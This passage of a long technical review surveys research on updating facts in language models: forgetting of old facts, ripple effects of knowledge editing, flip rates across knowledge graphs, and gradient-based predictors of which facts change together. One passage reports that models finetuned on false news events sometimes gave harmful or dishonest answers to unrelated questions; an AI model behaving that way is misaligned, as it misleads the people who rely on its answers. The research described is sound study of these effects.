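Statements of these forgotten facts also kept most of the log-probability they had gained, but that is only indirect evidence that the model retains the facts. O'Neill and colleagues measured the gain relative to the original model, before it was trained on any of the twenty facts. Training on a series of strange declarative sentences might make all such sentences more probable, including ones the model never saw. Measuring the change for untrained statements would show how much of the remaining gain is specific to the trained facts. The researchers also say they haven't shown that the lost answers can be recovered.

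Varying the examples did not prevent wider damage either. After the model was trained on twenty facts in that form, its score on 100 unrelated maths, knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81% to 62%. It could still use a fact supplied in context, but its score on this task, tested with facts it had never trained on, fell from 83% to 74%.

The varied text may have helped mainly because it changed the model less. Repeating one sentence for 24 steps moves the weights further than training on 24 different examples does, and the researchers did not correct for this difference. Most of the facts also contradicted common knowledge, so the experiment can't show whether new facts consistent with it would have done less damage.

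O'Neill and colleagues also tried a penalty that pushes each new LoRA to respond to different directions in the model's internal signals than earlier LoRAs do. Accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts was 47% with the penalty and 44% without. The similar restriction to little-used neurons in GPT-2 helped about as little. In this case, the overlap between the LoRAs was already below 1% of its maximum, so the penalty had little to remove.

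### Additions that hide old facts

Additions did little harm in GPT-2, but that result does not always hold. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) finetuned OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on new facts that contradicted nothing, without replay. They tracked CounterFact facts that the model had learned in ordinary pretraining and had answered correctly before finetuning. Recall of these old facts collapsed before the model could recall almost any of the new ones.

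Whether the model's recall of the old facts recovered depended on the new facts. When it learned about invented people with randomly assigned companies, cities, countries and languages, its recall of the old facts recovered without further training on those facts, then slowly declined again. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact.

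Palit and colleagues explain the collapse using a much smaller model in which they could follow each step. A model's internal states for all factual questions are partly alike. When all the new answers come from one region of the vocabulary, early training takes a shortcut and shifts the internal states for all these questions towards that region, including those for questions about old facts, whose answers lie elsewhere. The model still retains the information that distinguishes old facts from one another, but it now scores the new kind of answer above the correct one.

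For randomly assigned facts, a general bias toward company names soon stops helping, because it doesn't identify which company is correct. To get the individual answers right, training has to undo this bias, and the model can then recall the old facts again. With real products, the bias stays useful because a car model hints at its maker, so training never undoes it.

The researchers then tested this on OLMo by removing the single strongest direction from the change that finetuning had made to each weight matrix. This restored most of the lost facts for both kinds of new fact, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The recovery is better evidence of hidden knowledge than a leftover probability, because the model gave the old answers again. The later, slow decline did not reverse in the same way, and Palit and colleagues regard it as real erasure. They studied only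 one pretrained model, and their two kinds of new fact differ in more than whether the subject hints at the answer.

The same mechanism may have caused some of the damage in the other two experiments. Repeating a single statement 24 times concentrates training on one answer as much as possible, and Qwen3 then produced recent facts where they didn't belong. GPT-2 lost old facts in runs where it had learned hardly any of the new versions, as would be expected partway through such a collapse. Nobody has tested this explanation by removing the strongest direction from either model's update.

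### Newer web pages with little net loss

*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* describes a more realistic update than training on a thousand bare sentences. The researchers continued pretraining six open models (OLMo 2 1B and 7B, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemma 3 1B) on web pages collected after each model's original data ended. The main training set held 6 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages.

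The models answered questions generated from daily news, split by whether the news came before or after the model's cutoff. The score was macro-F1, which weights each possible answer equally, so a model gains nothing by always choosing the more common one. On news from after the cutoff, the average score rose by 0.043. On older news, where the earlier experiments would suggest a loss, it rose by 0.027, and five of the six models improved. Every model's average over thirteen general benchmarks stayed within 0.01 of its starting point.

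The researchers attribute the lack of net loss mainly to overlap between web crawls. Common Crawl, the source of the pages, takes repeated snapshots of the web. FineWeb removes duplicates within a snapshot but keeps those that recur across snapshots, because removing them all had made the data worse. Only about 30 to 40% of the addresses in the snapshots were new. The rest had been crawled before, and their text might or might not have changed. A model that trains on a new snapshot therefore also trains again on much of what it learned earlier, which amounts to unplanned replay.

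The same overlap can work against a revision. If a crawler returns to a site that still has the uncorrected French directive, the update includes another copy of the one-year rule. The study did not count these stale copies or the pages that contradicted something the model had learned.

Repeated updates didn't cause a cumulative loss either, at least in one model. After Llama 3.2 3B trained on three successive half-years of data, its score on older news was 0.535, compared with 0.536 before any update. Every round of training included replay of earlier data.

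### What the averages leave out

The researchers' separate counts of gained and lost answers are less reassuring than the averages. The first three columns below show the counts for true/false questions about older news, as a percentage of all questions. The last column shows the flip rate, which is the losses divided by the share of questions each model answered correctly at the start.

| Model | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net | Flip rate, approximate |
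|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 26.0 | 9.3 | +16.7 | 15% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20.7 | 13.1 | +7.7 | 22% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 20.0 | 12.3 | +7.7 | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.3 | 10.4 | +3.0 | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2 | 8.5 | −0.3 | 11% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7 | 10.2 | −2.5 | 17% |

Every model got at least a tenth of its previously correct answers wrong afterwards. The figures are rough, and some don't agree with accuracies given elsewhere in the paper. For example, OLMo 2 7B's accuracy there rises from 62% to 69%, a gain of 7 points rather than 16.7.

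Gains and losses also rose together. Across 191 pairs of measurements from different models, learning rates and training sets, the best-fitting line was

$$\text{losses} = 0.60 \times \text{gains} + 2.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

On this estimate, a model that newly answers 10% of the questions would lose about 8.5%, and one that newly answers 20% would lose about 14.5%. The loss shrinks relative to the gain as a model learns more, but no version of the training produced a large gain with almost no loss.

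Some of the flips may be changed guesses rather than forgotten facts. A model that guesses on every true/false question, both before and after training, will on average turn a quarter of its answers from right to wrong and another quarter from wrong to right. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) also counts changes in individual answers, but corrects for chance to estimate how many items the model knew before training and got wrong afterward. Without such a correction, the flip rates above could overstate the loss considerably, since some of these models began at only 55 to 60% accuracy.

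Guessing can also hide losses, because a model that has forgotten whether a statement is true will still get it right half the time. In the GPT-2 and Qwen3 tests, the models had to produce the answer, so a forgotten fact nearly always counted as wrong. This difference in testing could explain part of the gap between a collapse and "no catastrophic forgetting". On multiple-choice questions about older news, which are harder to guess, two of the six models lost more correct answers than they gained.

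The positive averages may also hide some lost facts. The researchers wrote extra questions about events after the last training page, which the models could not have read about. Five of the six models improved on these too, by an average of 0.028 across all six. The researchers see this as better knowledge and reasoning about the period. Training may also have made the models better at answering such questions in general, and a similar gain on older news would offset some lost facts in the averages.

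### What could explain the disagreement

The experiments differ in nearly everything at once.

| | *In Praise of Stubbornness* | O'Neill and colleagues | Palit and colleagues | *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | Qwen3-4B | OLMo 2 1B | Six models, 1 to 8 billion weights |
| Training text | Single sentences | One fact at a time, repeated or varied | Documents stating new facts | Billions of tokens of web pages |
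| Share of contradictions | None or all | Most | None | Not counted |
| Replay | None | None | None | Extensive, through return visits |
| Test | Giving the answer | Open questions | Giving the answer | True/false and multiple choice |
| Loss of old knowledge | Small from additions, severe from contradictions | Severe or moderate, depending on form | Severe, partly reversible | Little or none on average |

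Model size is the least likely of these differences to explain the results. OLMo 2 1B, which appears in two of the studies, lost much of its recall when trained on a narrow set of new facts but improved overall when trained on web pages. Contradictions harmed GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights and is larger than four of the six models that did well when trained on web pages. However, the studies tested no model above 8 billion weights, so they provide little evidence about the much larger models that most people use.

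The form of the training text is the explanation with the best experimental support, because O'Neill and colleagues changed the form while keeping the facts the same. Text from a web crawl is extremely varied. Training on it changes the weights in many different directions, and its answers don't all come from one small part of the vocabulary, which should prevent the shared push if Palit and colleagues' account is right.

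Learning rate plays some part. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Gemma 3 1B did best on news questions at a rate of about 0.00003. At ten times that rate, its accuracy on older news fell below where it started, but its average on general benchmarks kept rising, so a developer who watched only the benchmarks would have missed the drop. Palit and colleagues also found deeper collapses at higher rates in their small models. GPT-2 small was trained at 0.0005, which is higher than any full-model rate in the web study. But GPT-2 XL still lost old facts when it was trained on contradictions at the best rate from a search that went no higher than 0.00001, so a low rate is not enough by itself.

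Replay fits what Wang and colleagues found with invented biographies, and the web study's researchers favour it as the explanation. These researchers conclude that catastrophic forgetting is specific to training on data with no overlap, but their own experiments don't test this, since every run used overlapping data. They argue that a fully separate training set is not feasible, because most developers keep their original data secret, and that removing all repeats across snapshots would lower the quality of the data anyway. One could still test the claim partially by training a model only on pages from addresses that no crawler had visited before and comparing it with a model trained on the same amount of ordinary crawl data. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, one could also remove passages the model had already been trained on.

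This comparison was meant to isolate the effect of contradiction. Palit and colleagues show that a model can lose access to old facts without it. Of the four studies, only the GPT-2 experiments varied contradiction, and it made a very large difference there. The web study can't show that contradictions are harmless when mixed with much other text, because it didn't count them or look at what happened around them. None of the four combined contradictions with replay. A researcher could do so by writing two sets of documents in the same varied style, one revising facts that a recent model learned in pretraining and one adding facts of the same kind. The researcher would train the model on each set, with and without old material and at several learning rates, then measure the flip rate on unrelated facts using questions that are hard to answer by guessing.

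## Which connected facts change and which do not

A revision should change some answers besides the one it states. The corrected directive, for example, should change the advice to the haulier who wants to delete records from eighteen months ago. Other answers are just as closely connected with the revised one but should stay the same. The four-month period for averaging working hours is also a length of time in the same directive, but the correction doesn't change it.

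A model can therefore fail in two ways after learning the correction. It can give the two-year rule and still answer that the haulier may discard the records, or it can start giving "two years" as the averaging period.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measure the two failures separately. For each edit they list the facts that should change with it and those that should not, then calculate two rates:

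$$\text{positive ripple rate} = \frac{\text{facts that should change and now have the right new answer}}{\text{all listed facts that should change}}$$

$$\text{negative ripple rate} = \frac{\text{facts that should stay, but went from right to wrong}}{\text{all listed facts that should stay}}$$

On average, five knowledge editing methods tested on GPT-J made 62.5% of the changes that should have followed from an edit (the positive rate), but also changed 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same (the negative rate).

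A method that spreads an edit further does not always do more damage. GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts to spread each edit, made the largest share of the wanted changes, at 68.2%, and did the least damage, at 54.5%. AlphaEdit does fit the pattern of a trade-off, since it made 66.8% of the wanted changes and did the most damage, at 71.2%.

### Consequences that editing methods missed

Huang and colleagues took their edits from RippleEdits, an early benchmark in this research. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They argued that researchers had been checking only whether an edit succeeded and whether facts about other subjects stayed the same. They proposed six further tests, illustrated here with an invented edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

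| Test | What the edited model should answer | Should the edit change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Nicholas Carminowe's sibling is Prince | Yes |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | Yes |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe | Yes |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson, Prince's full name, has the same new sibling | Yes |
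| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | No |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same person | No |

The edits came from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Half were real facts that entered or changed in the database after July 2022. The other half were false, such as London being the capital of France. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that succeeded and only questions the model could answer before the edit, so a low score doesn't simply mean the model lacked the background knowledge.

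"Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models" tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, a method that trains a second network to produce the edits, on models of 1.5 to 20 billion weights. Average accuracy ranged from 38 to 66%. The models applied an edit to other names for the same subject with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting. In GPT-2 XL, the three methods scored much lower on logical generalisation (27 to 39%) and the two kinds of composition (14 to 39%). They also scored only 34 to 39% on relation specificity, which tests facts about the subject that should have stayed the same, so the edits damaged most of the tested facts.

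When an edited model missed a consequence of the edit, it usually didn't repeat its old answer. Cohen and colleagues read 200 wrong answers from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model after edits with ROME. The model kept its original answer in 20.5% of them, avoided answering in 45% with words such as "unknown", and in the rest named something wrong or produced unrelated text.

Supplying the new fact in context, with a prompt that began "Imagine that", worked better than changing the model's weights. It beat ROME, a weight-editing method, by 29 points on LLaMA and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX, the largest model whose weights were edited.

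These results are now mostly of historical interest, because both the models and the editing methods have improved. Huang and colleagues' new method accounts for both kinds of connected fact before it changes any weights. On Llama 3 8B it scored 72.1% on logical generalisation and 72.4% on relation specificity, while the best of nine other methods reached 63.1% and 58.7%. Every method in that comparison received a list of the connected facts to change or protect, which a developer training on a new document does not have.

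### Update articles and questions that need reasoning

RippleEdits presents each edit as a bare fact, but most revisions arrive in longer documents that explain what happened. Li and Goyal built the Knowledge Update Playground, the source of the earlier H&M example, to imitate this. They started with 1,000 people, companies, festivals and other entities that their test models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, could describe reasonably well. They used GPT-4o to list current facts about each entity that could plausibly change, then to make up a change and a series of events leading up to it. They kept a change only if the test models classified the old version as true and the new version as false.

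GPT-4o then wrote five news articles about each change, for different audiences. Li and Goyal added an average of 48 real articles about each entity to make the training text more like a real news collection. The invented articles made up 3.3 million of the 55.7 million tokens. About 90% of the changes altered the whole statement, whereas earlier benchmarks had only swapped a name, number or place.

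In one invented change, the Edinburgh International Science Festival gives up all private sponsorship. A direct question asks which of four statements about the festival is true. An indirect question asks which events Baillie Gifford, one of the festival's sponsors, still supports, without mentioning the festival. A model that includes the festival in its answer has failed to apply what it learned.

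Li and Goyal wrote 60 indirect questions by hand, because GPT-4o couldn't produce them reliably. They used only changes for which both models had answered the direct questions correctly, so the models had at least learned to recognise the new version. After continued pretraining, the models scored below 2% on these indirect questions, except that Mistral scored 3.0% after training on articles rewritten in several styles. The models repeated the old version in 78 to 85% of their answers.

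The 2% figure slightly understates how well the models did. A good answer about Baillie Gifford could leave the festival out, and Li and Goyal put such answers in a separate category, which held 15 to 22% of the total. The models may have applied the change in some of these answers and omitted the festival by chance in others. About four answers in five were still plainly out of date. The questions were hard even for a model with the right article in context, which gave the old version 25.5% of the time.

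Li and Goyal suspected that models had learned the new versions but went on giving the old ones whenever a question resembled their original training text. Their remedy, memory conditioned training, puts the new articles next to the model's old knowledge:

1. Before the update, the model writes an encyclopedia-style article about the entity from memory.
2. The training software cuts this article into pieces and puts a random piece in front of each new document about the entity.
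3. The model trains on the new document with the old piece in view. The loss ignores the old piece, so training doesn't reinforce it.
4. When a question arrives later, the model first writes down what it remembers about the subject, then answers.

Memory conditioned training helped with direct questions. When the options included both the old and new versions of a fact, Llama chose the new one 45.1% of the time, compared with 19.7% for the best alternative training method. Without the written recall, the score fell to 7.6%. For Mistral, training on the rewritten articles worked better than memory conditioned training, at 40.4% against 34.5%. Memory conditioned training barely affected the indirect questions, on which Llama scored 0.8% and Mistral 1.8%.

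One possible reason is that nothing in the sponsorship question prompts the model to recall the festival. Models do far better on questions that lead them to the changed fact. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää et al., 2026) taught Qwen3-32B invented but realistic changes, such as a new chief executive of McDonald's called Robert Sterling, and then asked questions like "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?" After ordinary finetuning on direct questions, the model answered 86.5% of these multi-step questions correctly. Training on multi-step questions raised this to 93.8%. On questions that combined two or three new facts, it raised accuracy from 36.5% to 71.9%.

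### Correct answers lost up to five links away

Both RippleEdits and the Knowledge Update Playground test consequences chosen in advance. Cohen and colleagues note that a new capital for France shouldn't affect the population of Poland, but acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't check this. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for damage to facts much less closely connected to the update.

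The researchers built a graph called FACTPROP, which contains 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities. They generated candidate facts with a DeepSeek model and kept those they could verify in Wikidata. They included only questions with one clear answer, such as a country's capital, and not those with several, such as the names of someone's children. Two facts are one link apart if they share an entity. For example, "The Louvre is in Paris" is one link from "The capital of France is Paris", and other facts about the Louvre can be two links from the fact about France's capital.

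For each update, Zhang and colleagues replaced a true answer with a plausible false one, such as Lyon for the capital of France. They trained the model with LoRA on 150 questions and answers that stated the false version. To limit the damage, they mixed in 400 true ones from distant parts of the graph and 100 from other domains. They then tested up to 30 facts at each distance from one to five links, using only those that the model had answered correctly before the update. If $C_d$ is the number of these facts at distance $d$, and $F_d$ is the number that the model then gets wrong, the flip rate at that distance is

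$$FR_d = \frac{F_d}{C_d}$$

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-2B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights. Across about 139,000 tests, 36% of previously correct answers became wrong. The rate was 38% for the 2B model, 52% for the 9B model, 34% for the 27B model and 21% for Gemma. Zhang and colleagues describe the 2B model as the most resistant, but Gemma, the largest, had the lowest rate in these totals. Correct answers became wrong at all five distances.

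Some of the flips close to an update may have been correct. If a company's headquarters moves from Paris to Berlin, the answer to "In which country is the company based?" should change too. FACTPROP counts any change from the original answer as an error, even when the change follows from the update. This probably matters little five links away, where few facts depend on the update. The scoring also requires an exact match with an accepted answer, so a model that added a few words to a correct reply would seem to have forgotten the fact.

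### Widely referenced answers

Zhang and colleagues measured a fact's popularity by counting how many facts in the graph have the same answer. "United States" has the highest count because it answers questions about many cities, companies and people. The count correlates only moderately with how often an entity's name appears in Wikipedia (0.41) and with page views (0.26), so it measures something a little different from fame.

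In all four models, facts with popular answers flipped more often than facts with rare ones, even when the update concerned a rare fact. This is surprising because rare facts are usually harder for models to learn and keep. Zhang and colleagues suggest that popular facts share more of the components the model uses for recall, so more updates disturb them.

Guessing could also account for part of the difference. A model that hasn't learned where a company is based may output "United States" and be right. The researchers would then count the fact as known, and any update that changed the model's default answer would appear to change that fact. They could check this by keeping only facts that the model gets right across several wordings of the question.

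They also report that updates to popular facts do more damage than updates to rare ones, as the paper's title states. The evidence for this is weaker, because the pattern was clear only in Qwen3.5-9B and another experiment on the same model contradicts it. In that experiment, ten updates to rare facts gave an average flip rate of 85.1%, compared with 80.5% for ten updates to popular facts. The attention results were also mixed. In the three models examined, updates to popular facts disturbed attention more for facts one link away, but not consistently beyond that.

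Confusion between similar names explains little of the damage. An update about Apple Inc., for example, might spoil a fact about Apple Corps, the Beatles' company. Zhang and colleagues scored the similarity of the names from 0 to 1 and compared it with the flip rate:

| Similarity of names | Share of tests (%) | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 27.5 | 35.1 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 62.5 | 35.6 |
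| 0.4 to 0.8 | 9.2 | 39.2 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 | 63.5 |

Nearly identical names raised the risk of flipping, but they were too rare to matter much overall. Among facts at the same distance from the same update, the average correlation between similarity and flipping was almost exactly zero.

### Whether the links carry the damage

If errors spread through the links between facts, an update should not affect facts unconnected to it. As a control, Zhang and colleagues asked each updated model the same 50 unrelated questions. They write that stable performance on these questions would rule out a general collapse, but the paper doesn't report the scores.

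Another of their experiments suggests that models can lose facts that are not connected to the update. They trained models on 100 false facts at once, taken from either CounterFact or MQuAKE, a benchmark of multi-step questions, and then tested facts that shared no entity with the updates. Qwen3.5-9B lost about 90% of its correct answers with either set. Gemma lost 76.5% after the CounterFact updates but only 9.3% after those from MQuAKE. Training on 100 updates at once is harsher than training on one, so these figures can't replace the missing control, but they do show that this kind of training can ruin facts that share no entity with the update.

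In one experiment with single updates to Qwen3.5-9B, the flip rate was 93.9% for facts one link from the updated fact and still 74.6% at five links. The updates may cause general damage at any distance, plus a moderate additional effect on nearby facts. The graph also contains very popular entities, so two facts that both lead to "United States" may be only a few links apart and have nothing else in common.

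Damage fades more clearly when researchers measure distance by meaning. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) studied unlearning, which tries to remove a body of knowledge from a model, in this case hazardous biology. It tested Llama3-8B-Instruct on about 353,000 questions at increasing distances from the removed topics. With all eight unlearning methods, accuracy fell most near the target and less further away. Removing a topic is a different task from changing one answer, so the two results don't conflict. Given both results, a developer who checks only the closest facts, or only distant ones, may miss some of the damage.

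### Protecting popular facts during an update

If popular facts are the most vulnerable, they may also be the most useful ones to protect. Zhang and colleagues tried this with PopAnchor, a form of replay that uses a small set of questions with popular answers, called anchors. The model doesn't relearn the answers from documents. Instead, a penalty discourages training from changing the probabilities that the original model gave:

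$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{update}} + 0.1\sum_{x \in A} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{before}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{after}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here A is the set of anchors. The term D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they move apart. The anchors came from parts of the graph with no path to the updated facts, so they didn't include the facts that the researchers later tested. With 100 anchors, the flip rates for Qwen3.5-9B were:

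| Anchors | 1 link | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 79.6 | 79.2 | 76.3 | 74.6 | 79.8 |
| Random | 82.0 | 75.8 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 71.9 | 74.7 |
| Rare answers | 92.5 | 72.1 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 65.2 | 71.6 |
| Popular answers | 81.1 | 66.1 | 69.5 | 63.4 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

Popular anchors worked best on average, and as few as five of them helped somewhat. But the model still lost about two thirds of what it had known, and rare anchors were nearly as good beyond the second link. Anchors of any kind reduced the losses, which supports the idea that much of the damage is general.

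PopAnchor also gave the lowest flip rates after the batches of 100 updates. It lowered Qwen3.5-9B's rate from 89.9 to 72.1% with CounterFact and from 89.7 to 41.4% with MQuAKE. It lowered Gemma's from 76.5 to 55.7% and from 9.3 to 6.2%. Oddly, random anchors raised Gemma's rate on MQuAKE from 9.3 to 35.1%, which suggests that individual results vary a good deal. The comparison does not show whether models learn the new version as well with anchors as without them, and a penalty on change could reduce damage partly by weakening the update itself.

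### Whether a true revision would behave the same way

Every FACTPROP update is deliberately false, which lets the researchers control what changes. But a developer wants to know what happens after a true revision, such as the corrected directive.

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) argues that truth should make no difference in finetuning, because the training loss has no term for it. By this argument, a model cannot distinguish an update that contradicts its prior knowledge from a falsehood.

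The argument holds for a single sentence in isolation, but other documents usually reflect a true revision too. When a company changes its chief executive, later articles quote the new one, describe the new one's decisions and call the old one "former". Many of the consequences therefore appear in the training text, and the model doesn't have to infer them. The false claim that Lyon is the capital of France has no other documents to support it, and any replayed text about Paris counteracts the update.

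Support from other documents doesn't make a claim true, and the models in Krestnikov's maths experiments didn't discount a false rule that was consistent. Krestnikov had expected them to discount such a rule more strongly if it was more complicated to store, but they did not.

The way a revision is presented also affects how the model changes. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues finetuned Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of twelve news events, using one of two sets of training answers. One set came from a model told to assert the false version without admitting that it was false. The other came from a model given a coherent account of a world in which the event had happened. Both sets taught the finetuned model to state the false version, but the coherent account left it with less internal preference for the true one. Models trained on false facts also sometimes gave harmful or dishonest answers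 to unrelated questions. For eleven of the twelve events, they did so less often with the coherent account.

Plausibility seems to help too. Gao and colleagues compared their realistic changes with implausible ones, such as Swedish becoming the official language of Japan. After ordinary finetuning, Qwen3-32B could state nearly all the new facts of both kinds. The difference was in the connected answers:

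| | Realistic changes | Implausible changes |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions answered with the new fact (%) | 86.5 | 23.7 |
| Neighbouring facts still correct (%) | 88.4 | 52.7 |

Both kinds of failure were much worse for the implausible changes. When the model reasoned step by step, it sometimes recalled an implausible fact, labelled it "fictional" and went back to its earlier answer. But the two sets differ in other ways, for example because questions about the implausible changes could require up to four new facts at once, which makes them harder however believable the facts are. Both sets were invented, so the comparison is about plausibility rather than truth.

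RippleEdits includes both recent real facts and randomly chosen false ones. LLaMA, edited with ROME, averaged 60.8% on the real facts and 48.7% on the false ones. Most of the real facts were new to the model, whereas the false ones replaced facts it had learned. The gap may be because models absorb additions more easily than contradictions, rather than because the real facts are true.

Updates with real documents appear to have had much milder effects than those in FACTPROP, at least on average. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, a test of common sense was the only general benchmark on which any model lost more than 0.02. The largest losses were in the OLMo 2 models, which had also gained the most on news questions. But this training used billions of varied tokens rather than 150 versions of one claim, so the form of the training could explain the milder effects as easily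 as whether its content was true.

A better way to isolate the effect of falsehood is to train two copies of a model on matching statements, true for one copy and false for the other. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) did this with statements about capitals in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. In Qwen3.5-9B, training on the false statements lowered the score on the MMLU exam questions by 4.39 points. Training on the true statements lowered it almost as much, so falsehood accounted for only 0.31 points of the drop and the rest came from the training itself.

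Whether the training statements were false mattered more for answers that depended on the capitals. Tian and Rizoiu had eight models play a game in which a fixed rule used the model's yes-or-no answers about groups of cities to pick a capital from eight cards. The models trained on false statements did worse in every case, by 3 to 26 points. When asked directly, these models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time, but their answers in the game led to it in only 3 to 21% of rounds.

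The true statements in this comparison repeated what the models already knew, so they were not revisions. Tian and Rizoiu also tested something closer to a correction, by training models on the true statements after they had learned the false ones. The original pretraining also supported the true statements, which is more support than most corrections have. The models gave the right capitals again when asked directly, but their decisions in the game did not recover.

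## Why changes spread to facts the document never mentions

Correcting one French rule gives a model no reason to change its answers about rest breaks, let alone film stars. But in the experiments on connected facts, updates changed answers about facts up to five links away, and sometimes about facts with no link to the update. Researchers have proposed three explanations. Facts may share weights, so changing one changes others. An update may distort how the model arranges related things internally. Or a newly learned word may become more likely in places where it doesn't belong, an effect called priming.

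### Shared weights

The effect of one training step on a different fact follows from the way training works. Let θ stand for all the weights, and L_A and L_B for the losses on facts A and B. A step on A with learning rate η gives new weights

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_A$$

For a small step, the loss on B changes by roughly its own gradient times the change in the weights:

$$L_B(\theta') - L_B(\theta) \approx \nabla L_B \cdot (\theta' - \theta) = -\eta\,\nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B$$

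The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Suppose a model has two weights, the learning rate is 0.01 and the gradient for A is (3, 1). If the gradient for B is (2, −1), the dot product is 5 and the step on A lowers B's loss by 0.05. If B's gradient is (−2, 1), the dot product is −5 and B's loss rises by 0.05. If B's gradient is (1, −3), the dot product is zero and B's loss stays the same, even though both facts depend on both weights.

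This formula does not depend on whether the facts are logically connected. It also describes only one small step, and because the gradients change after every step, the approximation gets worse over a long update.

Each gradient combines the error in the model's output with the influence of each weight on that output. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper about models that refuse harmless requests, restates a formula by Ren and Sutherland that separates the two. Leaving out the final conversion from scores to log-probabilities, a step on prompt A changes the scores for the first word after prompt B by

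$$\Delta z_B \approx -\eta\,K_{BA}\,(p_A - e_A)$$

p_A is the vector of the model's probabilities after prompt A, and e_A is 1 for the document's word and 0 for every other word. The term in brackets is therefore the same gradient as in the earlier example of "un" and "deux". K_BA measures how strongly the weights that control the scores after A also control the scores after B.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tested whether similar gradients reveal which facts will change together. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine of the angle between two gradients:

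$$\text{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P(a_x \mid q_x),\; \nabla_\theta P(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

Here q is a question and a is its answer. GradSim is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Unlike the dot product, it ignores their lengths, so it doesn't measure how large a change will be.

Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B with ROME and MEMIT, mainly using changes to well-known entities from RippleEdits. In one invented example, Leonardo DiCaprio becomes a citizen of Syria, and the model should then answer that his main language is Arabic. The higher the GradSim between the edited fact and a connected one, the more the connected fact tended to move to its correct new answer, with a correlation of up to 0.85. The data formed two clusters, which they attribute to successful and failed edits, so part of the correlation may reflect whether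 the edit worked.

High similarity doesn't mean that the change is right, as the paper's own failure cases show:

- **Negation.** After the edit, the models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The original and negated statements had very similar gradients, so the new answer spread to both.
- **Repeating the new answer.** Asked what language DiCaprio speaks, the models tended to answer "Syria". The gradient for that wrong answer resembled the edited fact's gradient more than the gradient for "Arabic" did.
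- **Other languages.** In Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, an edit in one language mostly failed to carry over to the other. GradSim between the two versions was close to zero.

GradSim was very high for negation, so the abstract is wrong to attribute all of these failures to low GradSim. For the driver directive, the language result means that a model trained on the French corrigendum might give the new rule in French but still give whatever it had learned before in English.

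Qin and colleagues also found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in an answer's probability on the two RippleEdits tests of facts that should stay the same. A developer could have used GradSim to guess which wanted changes would follow from an edit, but not which correct answers the edit might damage.

### A cheaper and better predictor

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, studied facts that an edit should leave unchanged. They compared GradSim with CLaRE, a measure that uses no gradients. CLaRE takes the model's internal state, the list of numbers computed at a chosen layer, at the last word of each fact's subject and calculates the cosine between the states for two facts.

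For each of three models, the researchers chose 1,000 pairs, each with one edited fact and one other fact. They applied five editing methods and measured how far the log-probability of the other fact's original answer moved, in either direction. The table gives the range of rank correlations across the five methods. A correlation of 1 means the measure put the pairs in exactly the right order.

| Model | GradSim | CLaRE |
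|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 |
| GPT-J | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 |

CLaRE also needs far less storage, about 16 kilobytes per fact for Llama 3 8B compared with 32 gigabytes for a full gradient. This let Baser and colleagues compare all 11,427 facts in their collection with one another. One cluster in GPT-J held 1,149 facts about 397 different subjects, and 88% of its links joined facts about different subjects. The fact with the most close neighbours was Kate Winslet's citizenship, which had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 others. A test set built from a knowledge graph would miss most of these.

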